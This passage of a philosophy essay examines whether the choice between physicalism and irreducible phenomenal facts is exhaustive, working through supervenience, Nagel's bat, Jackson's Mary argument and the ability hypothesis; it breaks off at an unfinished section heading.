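# The dilemma between physicalism and irreducible phenomenal facts: do the two options exhaust the possibilities?

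## The dilemma and the terms it uses

Physicalism is the view that everything, including minds, is either physical or a necessary consequence of the physical. Daniel Stoljar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism*, compares it to the ancient Greek philosopher Thales's doctrine that everything is water. Physicalists accept that there are animals, law courts and headaches, and hold that all of these must exist, given how the physical world is arranged. Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap of the Vienna Circle introduced the word "physicalism" into philosophy in the 1930s, and many philosophers now use "materialism" for the same view.

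The most serious objections to physicalism concern conscious experience. There is something it is like for a person to taste a lemon. A fact about what it is like for a subject to have an experience is a phenomenal fact. The sciences describe tongues, nerves and brains in terms that anyone can learn to understand, even without having tasted a lemon. A third-person description is one that a person can understand without having the experience described or occupying a particular position in the world.

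Together, these create the dilemma. If all facts are physical, then it seems a third-person description of experience could be complete, including everything about the taste of the lemon. If some fact is not physical, physicalism is false. This is awkward for anyone who thinks both that the world is entirely physical and that nobody could learn the taste of a lemon from a textbook.

Many philosophers are physicalists and so have a stake in the dilemma. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 51.9% of respondents accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, 32.1% accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism, and the rest gave some other answer. *The first-personal argument against physicalism* (List 2023) cites these figures.

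One of the plainest statements of the dilemma appears in *Does Consciousness Have Non-Causal Properties?*, a thread on the website Physics Forums. A contributor writing as Tournesol was responding to the suggestion that first-person perspectives arise because a subject operates "within" a physical system. Tournesol wrote that there either is or is not a physical account of this. If there is, the account reduces the first-person perspective to a third-person one. If there is not, something non-physical is already present. The opponent, "moving finger", accepted that these were the only two options but denied that a physical account must be a third-person one: "Physicalism does not necessarily imply 3rd person objectivism." Tournesol replied that physics is mathematical, that mathematics expresses structure and function, and that anyone can understand structure and function from the outside.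 On this view, a red square's squareness can be understood from the outside but its redness cannot. Neither persuaded the other, and professional philosophers still disagree about whether a physical account must be a third-person one.

### The argument in numbered form

The dilemma has three premises:

- D1. Either every fact is physical or some fact is not.
- D2. If every fact is physical, every fact about experience has a complete third-person description.
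- D3. If some fact is not physical, physicalism is false.

It follows that either every fact about experience has a complete third-person description or physicalism is false. Nothing stronger follows. A physicalist who expects the sciences to describe experience completely, given time, can accept all three premises without embarrassment. An argument against physicalism needs one more:

- D4. Some fact about experience has no complete third-person description.

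D4 and D2 together imply that some fact is not physical, so by D3 physicalism is false. Philosophers usually support D4 with thought experiments, above all Thomas Nagel's question of what it is like to be a bat and Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a colour scientist who has never seen colour.

Popular versions of the argument tend to be shorter. Eddy Nahmias (2012), answering a question from a member of the public, gave it two premises. The first is that if physicalism is true, someone who knew all the relevant physical facts about an experience should know what it is like without having had it. The second is that such a person would not know. The conclusion is that physicalism is false. Nahmias thought there were good reasons to reject both premises. The first premise combines the question of what would follow if every fact were physical (D2) with the question of whether physicalism requires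 every fact to be physical (D3), and a physicalist may want to answer these differently.

D1 is a different kind of premise from the others. It has the same form as "Either every swan is white or some swan is not", which is true whatever colour swans are. If "fact" and "physical" have settled meanings, D1 is true as a matter of logic and there is no third possibility. D1 would lose this guarantee if some facts were neither definitely physical nor definitely non-physical, or if "fact" meant different things before and after the "or". Still, a philosopher who wants to escape the dilemma is unlikely to succeed by attacking D1 directly. Whether the two options exhaust the possibilities depends on D2 and D3, the conditionals that lead from D1's uncontroversial alternatives to contentious ones. If either conditional is false, someone can accept D1 and avoid the forced choice.

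### Facts, supervenience and reduction

Some philosophers identify facts with true propositions, while others take a fact to be whatever in the world makes a proposition true. If facts are pieces of the world, then that a glass holds water and that it holds H2O are the same fact, since there is only one liquid in the glass. But a child can know that the glass holds water without knowing that it holds H2O, so if facts are what people learn, there are arguably two. In *Subjective knowledge*, Tim Crane counts facts by what people learn when he discusses Mary, and argues that this doesn't beg the question against physicalism, because everyone has to admit that knowledge has objects. He seems right, but this way of counting yields more facts than a count of the world's contents would, and the more finely one counts facts, the less obvious it is that a single non-physical fact would refute physicalism.

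The other term is supervenience, which philosophers use to explain what it means for the physical to necessitate everything else. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second differs too. The standard illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from David Lewis, is a picture produced by a dot-matrix printer. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but "all there is to the picture is dots and non-dots". Two pictures cannot differ in symmetry without differing in their dots. The reverse need not hold, since two symmetrical pictures can have different dots. On the physicalist view, the physical facts are like the dots, and all other facts, including facts about what anyone feels, are like the symmetry.

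Philosophers usually restate this in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. If physicalism is true of our world, then any world that matches ours in every physical respect, and contains nothing extra, matches it in every respect. The "nothing extra" clause, which Jackson proposed, lets physicalists accept that there could have been a world with all our physics and a ghost as well, while denying that ours is such a world.

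List takes the "cannot" in the definition of supervenience to mean metaphysical impossibility, which is stronger than being ruled out by the laws of nature. A dualist, who holds that experience is something over and above the physical, may believe that natural laws tie every brain state to a definite experience, so that nobody's experience ever changes without a change in the brain. But that dualist also believes that the laws could have been different, so the same brain could have gone with a different experience or with none. On this view, supervenience fails in the sense the dilemma requires.

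The other feature of supervenience is how little it explains. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* calls it "a pattern of property covariation". Critics worried early on that such a pattern might be only a sign that one thing determines another, and not the determining relation. Many philosophers now prefer to talk of "grounding", a relation that is meant to carry an explanation with it. Lewis's picture makes this gap easy to miss, because anyone who studies the dots can see why the picture is symmetrical. But the definition of supervenience allows one set of facts to fix another even if nobody could ever see why.

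Stoljar's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four meanings of "reduction." A reductionist might claim (1) that mental words have the same meaning as physical ones, (2) that laws connect the vocabulary of psychology with that of neuroscience so that one theory follows from the other, (3) that mental properties are physical properties, or (4) that someone who knew the relevant non-mental truths could work out the mental ones by reasoning alone. A reduction can hold in one sense and fail in another. For example, water is H2O, even though "water" and "H2O" do not mean the same thing.

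In this dilemma, an irreducible phenomenal fact is a phenomenal fact that is neither identical with, nor fully explained by, facts stated in non-phenomenal terms. Identity alone is therefore enough to make a phenomenal fact reducible, even without an explanation. Suppose someone holds that pain is identical with a certain brain process, but that no one will ever explain why that process hurts. This person believes in a permanent gap in our understanding, but not in irreducible phenomenal facts.

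### Four combinations

Exactly one of the two halves of D1 is true. Logic alone does not guarantee this for "physicalism is true" and "there are irreducible phenomenal facts", even though they sound like rival answers to one question. It allows four combinations, since both claims could be true, both could be false, or either could be true without the other.

| | There are irreducible phenomenal facts | There are no irreducible phenomenal facts |
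|---|---|---|
| Physicalism is true | Non-reductive physicalism about experience | Reductive physicalism; denial that there are phenomenal facts |
| Physicalism is false | Dualism about experience | A world with wholly functional minds and a non-physical life force |

Most of the debate is between reductive physicalists and dualists. The other two combinations test whether the options are exhaustive.

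An imaginary world shows how both statements can be false. Chen's *Revisiting the Logical Empiricist Criticisms of Vitalism* describes vitalists as holding that nonmaterial agents called entelechies govern living organisms. In the imaginary world, the vitalists are right about embryos. An entelechy guides each embryo into its adult form but plays no part in mental life. Minds in this world are wholly functional. Tasting a lemon is being in a state with certain causes and effects, so a full description of those causes and effects also describes the taste. There are therefore no irreducible phenomenal facts. Physicalism is still false there, because a world with the same physical facts and nothing more would lack the entelechies.

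Hardly anyone thinks our world is like this, but the example does not need to be realistic. It shows that refuting physicalism would not by itself establish anything about experience. It also shows that the "or" in the conclusion drawn from D1, D2 and D3 is inclusive, because in the toy world it is both true that experience has a complete third-person description and that physicalism is false.

It is much harder to say whether both statements can be true. List describes a popular family of views, "supervenience without reduction", on which mental properties are real and the physical facts fix them, but no one can describe or explain them in physical terms. He grants that this may be defensible for beliefs and preferences but argues that it fails for consciousness. The forum writer noAxioms (2025), in *First vs Third person*, holds a view close to the one List rejects for consciousness. This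 self-described "soft-line reductionist" has no difficulty with the idea that all mental activity supervenes on material interactions, but also grants that no third-person description can convey knowledge of a first-person experience. If that concession amounts to accepting D4, a physicalist who makes it has to give up D2 or D3.

If D2 and D3 both hold, a physicalist cannot accept D4. One way out is to give up D3 and say that irreducible phenomenal facts are not physical but are compatible with physicalism so long as they supervene on physical facts. The other is to give up D2 and say that these facts are physical but third-person language cannot fully express them. Robert Howell, who discusses a related "Dualist's Dilemma", takes roughly this second route.

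The PhilPapers survey hints that many philosophers are drawn to both sides of the dilemma. Of those who answered a further question, 62.4% said that there is a hard problem of consciousness, the problem of explaining why physical processes come with experience at all. That figure and the 51.9% for physicalism add up to 114.3%, so if the same people had answered both questions, at least 14% would have given both answers. This overlap is a rough guess, because fewer people answered the further question. Believing in a hard problem is also different from believing in irreducible phenomenal facts, since a physicalist can think experience is identical with something physical and still find the identity baffling.

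### The hidden premises

Much of the appeal of D2 and D3 comes from unstated assumptions, and D4 also rests on an assumption. Five assumptions need testing.

1. *Third-person terms can fully convey any physical fact.* D2 depends on this. Tournesol's chain of reasoning in *Does Consciousness Have Non-Causal Properties?* supports it for whatever physics describes. It supports it for every physical fact only if physics describes everything there is to the physical, and some physicalists doubt that.

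2. *Physicalism requires every fact to be physical.* This is D3 turned around. There are stronger and weaker versions of physicalism, and only the stronger ones carry the requirement. Crane argues that physicalists are making a claim about what the world contains, and that any claim about knowledge is secondary, so that they can and should accept facts that no physics book could contain. He makes the same case for general readers in *Science can't state all the facts*, where his target is the old picture of a "Book of the World" with every truth written down in it.

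3. *"Fact" and "physical" keep one sense throughout.* Suppose a "physical" fact is one that a person could learn from lessons, without any special experience, which is how Crane thinks Jackson's argument uses the word. Then D2 is true almost by definition, and D3 is doubtful, for why should a physicalist hold that everything is learnable from lessons? Now suppose a "physical" fact is one that involves only physical things and properties. D3 becomes far easier to accept and D2 becomes the doubtful one. An argument that takes the word in the lessons sense for D2 and in the other sense for D3 establishes nothing. Du (2024), in *From Realism to Illusionism*, a doctoral thesis, finds a dilemma in the definition itself: physicalists can widen "physical" to admit first-person experience, and risk having no distinctive view left, or keep it strict and leave the qualities of experience unaccounted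 for.

4. *There are phenomenal facts at all.* Illusionists hold that phenomenal consciousness is an illusion which cognitive processes generate, and Du regards their view as the radical position to which that dilemma has driven physicalism. If they are right, D4 loses its best candidates. D2 also becomes easier to satisfy, since a complete description of experience would then have no phenomenal facts to include.

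5. *Facts hold from no particular point of view.* List denies this. That I am now experiencing the bright light of a sunny day is, he thinks, a first-person fact, one that holds from my point of view and not from yours, and he argues that such facts do not supervene on third-person ones. If so, the "every fact" in D1 may not pick out a single stock of facts that is the same for everybody. Crane's subjective facts are tamer. A person needs a certain experience or position in order to learn them, but it does not follow that they hold only for the people who can.

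## What a third-person description would have to convey

D2 and D4 both depend on what makes a third-person description of an experience complete. Suppose Ann tastes a lemon at noon. A description of her experience might:

- refer to it, so that readers know which experience the writer means;
- allow readers to deduce every truth about it;
- give readers an understanding of what it was like.

The phrase "the taste Ann had at noon" is enough to refer to the taste of Ann's lemon. Deduction requires much more, because a clever enough reader would have to be able to work out everything true of the taste from a full account of Ann's tongue, nerves and brain. For the description to convey understanding, a reader who has never tasted anything sour would have to learn from it what the lemon tasted like, and know this as Ann does.

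The argument against physicalism works only if "complete" has the same meaning in D2 and D4. Someone could accept D2 on the grounds that physical terms can pick out any physical event, including one in Ann's brain, and accept D4 on the grounds that no book could teach anyone the taste of a lemon. Both reasons are sensible, but the first supports a claim about reference and the second a claim about understanding, so nothing about physicalism follows from D2 and D4 when they are read this way.

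If both premises are about reference, the argument fails. D2 is plausible on this reading, since if every fact is physical, some physical description presumably picks out each fact about experience. But D4 is false, because a person blind from birth can talk about the experience sighted people have when they look at ripe tomatoes, and can wonder what it is like. Dualists also refer to phenomenal facts in ordinary English whenever they argue that those facts are not physical. The argument therefore has to be about deduction or understanding.

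### Nagel's bat

Thomas Nagel's essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) is mainly about understanding. Nagel assumes that bats have experiences, which means there is something it is like to be a bat. Most bats find their way by sonar, making high-pitched cries and detecting the echoes. No human sense works like this, and we have no reason to think that sonar feels like anything we know. Imagining hanging upside down in an attic all day only gives a person an idea of what it would be like for a human to live as bats do.

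Nagel's argument combines a claim about experience with a claim about science. The first is that only someone who can take up the right point of view can understand what an experience is like. One person can often know what another's experience is like, so Nagel is not claiming that experiences are private. Two people are often similar enough to share a type of point of view, but a human and a bat are not.

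On this view, objective scientific accounts move away from any particular point of view. Nagel called the physical facts about an organism "objective facts par excellence" because creatures with very different senses could all understand them (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*). For most subjects this move is an advance. A Martian who could not see might still understand lightning as an electrical discharge, since there is more to lightning than the way it looks to us. It is much less clear what would remain of an experience without the point of view of the creature that has it, and a scientist who moves away from that point of view seems to get further from the experience itself.

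If Nagel is right, D4 is true as a claim about understanding. But he concluded only that we do not yet have any idea how physicalism could be true, and thought it would be a mistake to conclude that it is false. He compared our position to that of a pre-Socratic philosopher who is told, correctly, that matter is energy but lacks the concepts needed to see how it could be. Nagel also hoped for an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences to creatures that cannot have them, though he expected it to leave something out.

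Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, noticed that the target of Nagel's essay changes as it goes on. By the end, Nagel objects that every existing theory of mind, including those on which experiences have irreducible qualities, ignores points of view. If so, his argument is as much a problem for many dualists as for physicalists.

### Fred and Mary

Jackson wanted an argument against physicalism whose premises almost anyone would accept. He already believed in qualia, the felt qualities of experiences, such as the itchiness of itches. He thought it obvious that no physical information captures the smell of a rose, but admitted that many people did not. He used "physical information" to mean what the physical, chemical and biological sciences provide, and any information that comes with it. This includes a state's functional role, meaning what causes the state and what it causes.

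Jackson's first example was Fred, who has better colour vision than anyone else on record. When experimenters hand Fred a batch of ripe tomatoes, he sorts them into two roughly equal groups. If they shuffle the tomatoes while he is blindfolded and then let him look again, he sorts them into the same two groups. Fred says he sees two colours where other people see one. He calls them "red1" and "red2", and they look as different to him as yellow and blue. Physiologists find that his optical system separates two groups of wavelengths in the red part of the spectrum. Even if we learn everything physical about Fred, we still won't know what his extra colour is like.

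Jackson then imagined that Fred leaves his body to science and surgeons transplant his optical system into someone else. People would be enormously interested, because somebody would finally find out what Fred had been trying to describe. That interest would make no sense if we already knew everything about Fred.

Jackson makes the same point about ordinary colours with the example of Mary. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from a black-and-white television. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision and learns everything physical about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. It seems obvious to Jackson that when she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns something.

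Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, set out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Even so, she is missing some knowledge about other people, which she gains only when she gets out.
3. Therefore, there are truths about other people (and about Mary) that escape the physicalist story.

Jackson supported premise 1 by joking that if students could not learn physical facts from black-and-white television, the Open University would have needed colour sets. For premise 2, he remarked that Mary will not say "ho, hum" when she first sees red.

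The argument depends on what Mary didn't know about other people's experiences. Other people were having experiences of red throughout her studies, and she knew all the physical facts about those experiences. On her release, she realises that they had a feature which was conspicuous to the people having them and which she had missed. Her own experiences of red don't raise the same difficulty for physicalists. She had none before her release, so there were no facts about them for her to miss, and physicalists can agree that she learns about them once she has them, since her brain has changed too.

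Some people object to details of the story, for example that Mary might see colours when she rubs her eyes or dreams. The story works equally well if she is born unable to see colours and a medical procedure later cures her. Knut Nordby, a psychologist who specialised in colour vision and saw no colours at all, was in something like Mary's position before her release.

Daniel Dennett's objection is more serious. He thinks we underestimate what complete physical knowledge would be like, and that Mary would recognise colours the first time she saw them. If her captors tried to trick her with a blue banana, she would notice that it was the wrong colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Jackson's behalf that even if Mary can work out, when she sees red, that this must be the colour people call "red", she still forms new beliefs about what red experiences are like. If so, her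 earlier knowledge was incomplete.

Most people seem to agree with Jackson about Mary. In a survey by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner (2022), 82% of respondents said that Mary would not know what it is like to see red while she was in the room. This is good evidence that the intuition is not peculiar to philosophers, but weaker evidence that it is right, since the respondents knew no better than anyone else what it would be like to know a completed neuroscience.

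Jackson insisted that his argument differed from Nagel's in two ways. First, Nagel seemed to be asking how far we can extrapolate from our own experiences to a bat's. Jackson did not see why limits on human imagination should count against physicalism, which makes no special claims about what humans can imagine. He thought that if physicalism were true, Mary would not need to imagine anything, because she would already have the information. Second, Jackson's complaint was only that we lack knowledge of a property of Fred's experience, which we could come to know without becoming Fred. He was not asking what it is like to be Fred. Fred knows that he himself is seeing the extra colour, and nobody else can know this "from the inside", however much they learn about him.

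Terence Horgan pointed out in 1984 that "physical" is also ambiguous in premise 1. The lectures give Mary all the information that belongs to an adequate physical theory or follows from one. If that is all premise 1 means, the argument establishes only that some knowledge lies outside physical theory. To show that there is a non-physical fact, Jackson also needs Mary to know every fact about physical things and properties. Many physicalists think that she does, and that she comes to know one of those facts in a new way.

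### Could Mary work it out?

If both premises of the dilemma are about deduction, D2 means that a good enough reasoner could derive every truth about experience from physical truths, provided every fact is physical. D4 then means that there are truths about experience that no reasoner could derive from physical truths.

In 1925, C. D. Broad described a much better reasoner than Mary while arguing against a mechanistic version of physicalism. His "mathematical archangel" has unlimited mathematical skill and can perceive the microscopic structure of atoms. The archangel could work out the structure of ammonia and predict the changes it would cause in a human nose and the olfactory nerves. But he could not predict that ammonia would smell as it does "unless someone told him so or he had smelled it for himself".

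Broad's two exceptions are different. If someone told the archangel that ammonia has a smell, he would learn something he could not have predicted, that a smell accompanies the changes in the nose, but he still would not know what the smell is like. People have presumably told Mary all her life that tomatoes look red to them, and she still does not know what seeing red is like. So Broad's example is mainly about deduction, while Mary's ignorance is also a failure of understanding.

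Jackson also thought that Mary could not deduce what she was missing from what she already knew. He agreed that if she had only failed to follow through the consequences of her knowledge, her ignorance would be no threat to physicalism. But he found it very hard to believe that more logical skill and patience would fill the gap. He thought that when Mary saw red, she would not conclude that she could have worked it all out in the room.

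One reply is that Mary cannot deduce what red looks like because she does not yet have the concept she would need to state the conclusion. Martine Nida-Rümelin's example of Marianna helps here. Marianna also starts out in a black-and-white environment, but then moves to a house with red chairs, blue tables and abstract paintings. The house has no bananas, landscape pictures or other things from which she could learn which colour is which. Someone shows her a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide, and she wonders which has the colour that other people see when they look at a cloudless sky. She might guess the red one. She finds out only later, when she goes outside and looks up.

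Marianna takes separately two steps that Mary takes at once. First, by seeing the slides and the furniture, she gains phenomenal concepts, which are concepts of experiences that people form by having those experiences and attending to them. These concepts let her ask questions about colour experiences that she could not have asked before. Then, outside, she learns which of them applies to other people's experiences of the sky. On Nida-Rümelin's account, the knowledge argument is really about this later knowledge of what other people experience.

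This makes Marianna a better test of deduction than Mary. While looking at the slides, she has the concepts and all of Mary's physical knowledge about colour vision, but she still can't tell which slide matches the sky. With a spectrometer, she could measure the light from each slide, compare it with what she knows about skylight and pick out the blue one. But she would not be deducing the answer from physical truths alone, because she would also be relying on how the slide looks to her and on the assumption that it looks similar to people with similar brains.

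Marianna's case supports D4 only if we can trust our judgement about what follows from physical truths that nobody yet knows. Daniel Stoljar has argued that we cannot. Mary knows all the physical facts and we do not, so there may be some fact unknown to us that would let her deduce what red looks like. Tom McClelland (2019) developed this into a dilemma for Jackson's supporters. If they have no independent reason to think that a completed science would leave out experience, we should not accept their argument. If they do have such a reason, it would refute physicalism without Mary. The usual reason given is that physics describes only structure and function, which Tournesol relied on in the forum debate. Calling Mary's story redundant may be a little harsh, because a story can help people see the force of a reason, but McClelland seems right that it cannot replace the reason.

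D2 is also open to doubt. Jackson argued that physicalists have to treat complete physical knowledge as complete knowledge. If Mary's physical knowledge is not complete knowledge, then our world must differ from W(P), a world that matches ours physically and in which physical knowledge is complete knowledge. Since the two worlds match physically, they must differ in some non-physical fact, so physicalism is false of our world.

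The weak point is the assumption that W(P) is possible. Some physicalists hold that physical facts necessitate phenomenal facts even though nobody could deduce the latter from the former. On their view, W(P) is impossible because every world that matches ours physically contains the same experiences, and the Mary in each of them is as ignorant as ours. Jackson's reasoning works against these physicalists only if whatever the physical facts necessitate is also deducible from them, which they deny. Jackson himself had mentioned a possible model for their view in 1982. Some philosophers think that two worlds alike in every natural respect must be alike in beauty, even though beauty is not reducible to anything natural, and he allowed that qualia might depend on the physical in the same way.

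Jackson later changed his mind about the argument, giving up D4 but keeping D2. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he wrote that "the redness of our reds can be deduced in principle" from enough information about the physical nature of our world. He compared colour experience with motion. On one theory, motion is nothing more than being in different places at different times. Whether someone could deduce all the facts about motion from facts about positions depends on whether that theory is true of our world. He came to think that the sensory side of psychology can likewise be deduced from the physical facts in our world, despite appearances, though not in every possible world.

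A person can reasonably believe both premises when they are about deduction, as Jackson once did. But both need support that the story of Mary does not provide. D2 needs a reason to think that whatever some facts necessitate can also be deduced from them, and D4 needs a reason to think that future science will not surprise us.

### Would any lessons help?

The case for D4 is much stronger when D4 is a claim about understanding, and even some of Jackson's physicalist opponents agree that Mary could not learn in her room what red is like. Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, defended physicalism by arguing that knowing what an experience is like is having certain abilities, not knowing a fact. But he did not think that a good enough physics course could give Mary those abilities. In a passage that Crane quotes, he wrote that the original intuition was "that lessons couldn't help", and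 was never only about physics lessons.

Crane asks us to imagine that dualists have a complete psychology that describes states of consciousness and acknowledges that they are non-physical. If Mary studied this psychology in her room, she would still not know what it is like to see red. Crane calls the knowledge she can get there "book-learning", and its important feature is that someone can state it, whether in the language of physics or in any other. Crane also quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1927 that a blind man can know the whole of physics, and concluded that what sighted people know and he does not is no part of physics. But a blind man could also learn the whole of the dualists' psychology, so by the same reasoning, what sighted people know and he does not would be no part of that either.

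Paul Churchland had used a similar argument against Jackson in 1985. Suppose that minds depend on "ectoplasm", a non-material substance with a hidden constitution and its own laws. Mary learns everything about the ectoplasmic processes that underlie vision, but she still does not know what it is like to see red. If Jackson's reasoning is good, dualism must be inadequate too. Churchland thought that an argument that could refute any scientific account of experience, whatever it took minds to be made of, had to contain a mistake.

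Jackson replied that the two cases are not parallel. Lectures about qualia on black-and-white television would tell Mary some things about them. She might learn that the quality we associate with yellow is nearly as different from the one we associate with blue as white is from black. But a dualist has no reason to suppose that the lectures would tell her everything. By contrast, people can learn all of physics and functionalist psychology without a colour television. It is therefore plausible that Mary has the full story according to physicalism, but not that she has the full story according to dualism.

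Crane finds it implausible that a dualist psychology would provide a different kind of knowledge from a physicalist one. He answers that Churchland's conclusion does not follow. The argument implies that someone could know the full scientific account of our senses and still not know what it is like to see, but it does not rule out such an account. On this view, a complete science of vision is possible, but nobody should expect it to give blind people the experience of seeing or the knowledge that comes with it.

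Both answers seem right but incomplete. Jackson is right that a dualist can consistently deny that lectures would be complete, but a physicalist may want to deny it too. Jackson's reply shows that Mary can learn everything in the physicalist's *theory* from her television, but not that physicalists must regard the theory as everything there is to know about a physical world. If they need not, then physicalists and dualists are in the same position, as Churchland claimed. The ectoplasm example therefore challenges D2 without refuting D4. We need a reason to think that a lesson could convey what an experience is like if the experience were physical but not if it were ectoplasmic.

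### Howell's test for an objective theory

In *The Knowledge Argument and Objectivity*, Robert Howell (2007) thinks that Churchland is right about textbook dualism, but that the knowledge argument is sound once we correct its conclusion. Its proper target is objectivism, the view that all facts can be learned from descriptions, whatever experiences the learner has had. In Howell's version, Mary begins with all the *objective* information about the world, which is everything that anyone could convey to her through her screens. She gains further understanding when she leaves her room, so having all the objective information is not enough for a complete understanding of the world.

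Howell proposes that a theory is objective only if no one has to enter a state of any fully determinate type in order to fully understand states of that type. An objective theory of the experience of a particular shade of red, for example, cannot require its readers to have that experience. He accepts that, on his view, if there can be no complete objective theory of experiences, even God could not fully understand someone's experience of red without having one.

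A third-person description can easily meet this condition for most of nature. Howell imagines Mary's twin brother Mark, a doctor who knows everything about the pancreas, including the effects of a chemical called xtose. A colleague slips some xtose into Mark's breakfast, and his pancreas enters a state that he has studied in his patients. Mark learns nothing new about that state, because he did not need to be in it to understand it. If colour experience were like this, Mary would learn nothing new about it when she left her room.

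On this account of "objective", a theory is subjective if people can understand it only by undergoing particular experiences. Howell supports the account by arguing against two alternatives. On the first, a theory is subjective if it concerns things that could not exist in a world without subjects. But then any complete theory of our world would be subjective, merely because there are people in it. On the second, a theory is subjective if it is true only relative to someone's way of representing things. But people who deny that there can be a complete objective theory of consciousness do not usually mean this. Even someone who believed in souls, and thought that only a soul could understand one, should admit that there is an objective fact about how many souls there are.

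Howell also considers the objection that this would make some ordinary physics subjective. Suppose only one kind of microscope could detect a certain particle. Physicists would have to look at its display, and so have a particular kind of experience. But an engineer could make the microscope produce a sound instead, and there could in principle be other ways of detecting the particle, so no particular experience is logically necessary for understanding the particle.

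The condition is also more exact than the idea that some things cannot be put into words. Some musicians hear a piece in their heads when they read the score. Howell imagines people born with a similar gift for neuroscience, who have the corresponding experience whenever they read a description of a brain state. If Mary were one of these "neuro-sight-readers", she could learn what red looks like from a book in her black-and-white room. The description would still fail Howell's test, because it would work by giving her the experience, and the test requires that she be able to understand the experience without having it. This is a useful correction to any version of the argument that depends on what Mary can learn from her books.

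A dualist textbook that added non-physical substances or properties to physics would, like physics alone, leave Mary ignorant of what red is like if she could understand all of it without seeing any colours. Howell concludes that the argument refutes both objective physicalism and objective dualism. It does not help us choose between a physicalism and a dualism that both admit that some aspects of the world can be fully understood only through experience.

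Howell's argument applies this widely because he weakens its conclusion. He claims that Mary gains *understanding*, which he thinks even people who believe she gains only an ability must admit. He may be right, but a gain in understanding is not yet knowledge of a further fact, let alone a non-physical one. His version therefore strongly supports the thought behind D4 but gives much less support to D2. When D2 is about understanding, it amounts to the claim that physicalists must be objectivists about experience. Howell's argument refutes physicalists who claim that physics is an objective theory and can completely describe the world, but physicalists need some further reason to make that claim.

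Howell admits that some physicalists will reject his use of "objective". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sam Coleman (2022) distinguishes two senses of the word. In the first, a property is objective if anyone with sufficient cognitive and sensory equipment could understand it. In the second, people must be able to understand it without any specific kind of experience. Fred's extra colour, red1, meets only the first condition, because anyone who received Fred's optical system could know what red1 is like, but would have to see it first. Coleman argues that physicalists need objectivity only in the first sense, and that this is enough to block the knowledge argument.

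If Coleman is right, D2 is false as a claim about understanding, because a fact could be physical even though no one could grasp it without the relevant experience. But a dualist could say that red1 is a non-physical quality and that anyone with Fred's optical system would come to know it, given suitable laws connecting brains with experiences. Both physical and non-physical qualities would then be objective in Coleman's weaker sense, so a physicalist who relies on that sense still has to explain what makes Fred's extra colour physical.

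## Whether any fact is left out: abilities, acquaintance and illusion

Someone can agree that no lesson would teach Mary what red looks like and still deny that her lessons left out a fact. She may instead lack an ability or acquaintance with something. A person who has read every book about swimming may be unable to swim, and a biographer who knows all about a living poet may never have met him. If Mary's case is like either of these, a third-person description can include every fact about seeing red, and D4 is false.

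### Abilities

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis thought that Mary gains abilities when she leaves her room. Nemirow identified knowing what an experience is like with knowing how to imagine having it. Lewis also included the abilities to remember and recognise the experience. Philosophers call this view the ability hypothesis.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, argued that physicalists need to treat knowing what an experience is like as having certain abilities, not as having a special kind of information. His example was Vegemite, a yeast spread. People who have never tasted it do not know what it is like, and physiology lessons will not help them. For Lewis, to gain information is to rule out a way the world might have been. If tasting Vegemite rules out a possibility that complete physical knowledge had left open, then two possibilities can be physically alike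 yet differ in how Vegemite tastes, and physicalism is false. Lewis therefore said that the taster rules out nothing. She becomes able to recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict whether she would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream.

Lewis also described a machine that could be in Mary's position. It has a data bank, which stores information and reasons with it, and another part that makes a template of any pattern it meets and uses the template to recognize that pattern later. The data bank may hold a full description of a pattern the machine has never met, but the machine cannot make a template from a description. When the machine finally meets the pattern, it gains an ability but no information. Lewis suggested that we might be rather like this machine.

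Lewis's machine example shows that a purely physical thing could have all the information about a pattern and still need to encounter it, but not that Mary is such a thing. She seems to find something out, and nothing in Lewis's description of the machine corresponds to that.

Crane presses this point by suggesting that Mary might say "Red looks like this!" when she sees her first tomato. That is an indicative sentence, and it can be true or false. It would have been false if someone had shown her a tomato painted blue. Crane adds Brian Loar's observation that people can reason with the sentence, for example by saying that if red looks like this, dogs may or may not see it the same way. Only something true or false can stand in an "if" clause, and an ability is neither. Crane concludes that whatever abilities Mary gains, she also learns a truth.

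Defenders of the ability hypothesis can allow that Mary learns some truths when she gains her new abilities. Janet Levin pointed out in 1986 that someone who sees a new colour learns how it resembles other colours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Tye replied that this does not threaten the hypothesis as long as the person could have learned the same truths in another way. Mary could have read in her room that red is more like orange than like blue, but it is much less clear that she could have read what she now expresses by "Red looks like this".

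A better defence starts from the special sense in which Lewis used "information". Schwarz complains in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not* that almost everyone misses this sense, and so takes the hypothesis to exclude any knowledge that something is the case. If information is what rules out possibilities, Lewis can accept that Mary's sentence is true and that she could not have said it before, as long as he denies that it rules out any possibility she had left open. The joke tomato does not settle whether he is right to deny this. If the tomato in front of her were blue, Mary's "this" would pick out a different look, so she would be making a different claim, and the falsity of that claim would not make it a possibility that her actual claim rules out.

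The disagreement between Crane and Lewis is therefore partly about how to count facts. Crane counts them by what people learn, so he holds that Mary's lessons left one out. If we count by possibilities, as Lewis did, a physicalist can say that the lessons left out nothing. But the physicalist then has to show that Mary's new truth rules out no possibilities, and appealing to her new abilities does not show this. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* argues that equating Mary's new knowledge with abilities leaves open whether she learns new facts in acquiring them. This seems right, since a taxi driver's ability to get across a city may consist largely in knowing facts about its streets.

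### Is know-how a kind of factual knowledge?

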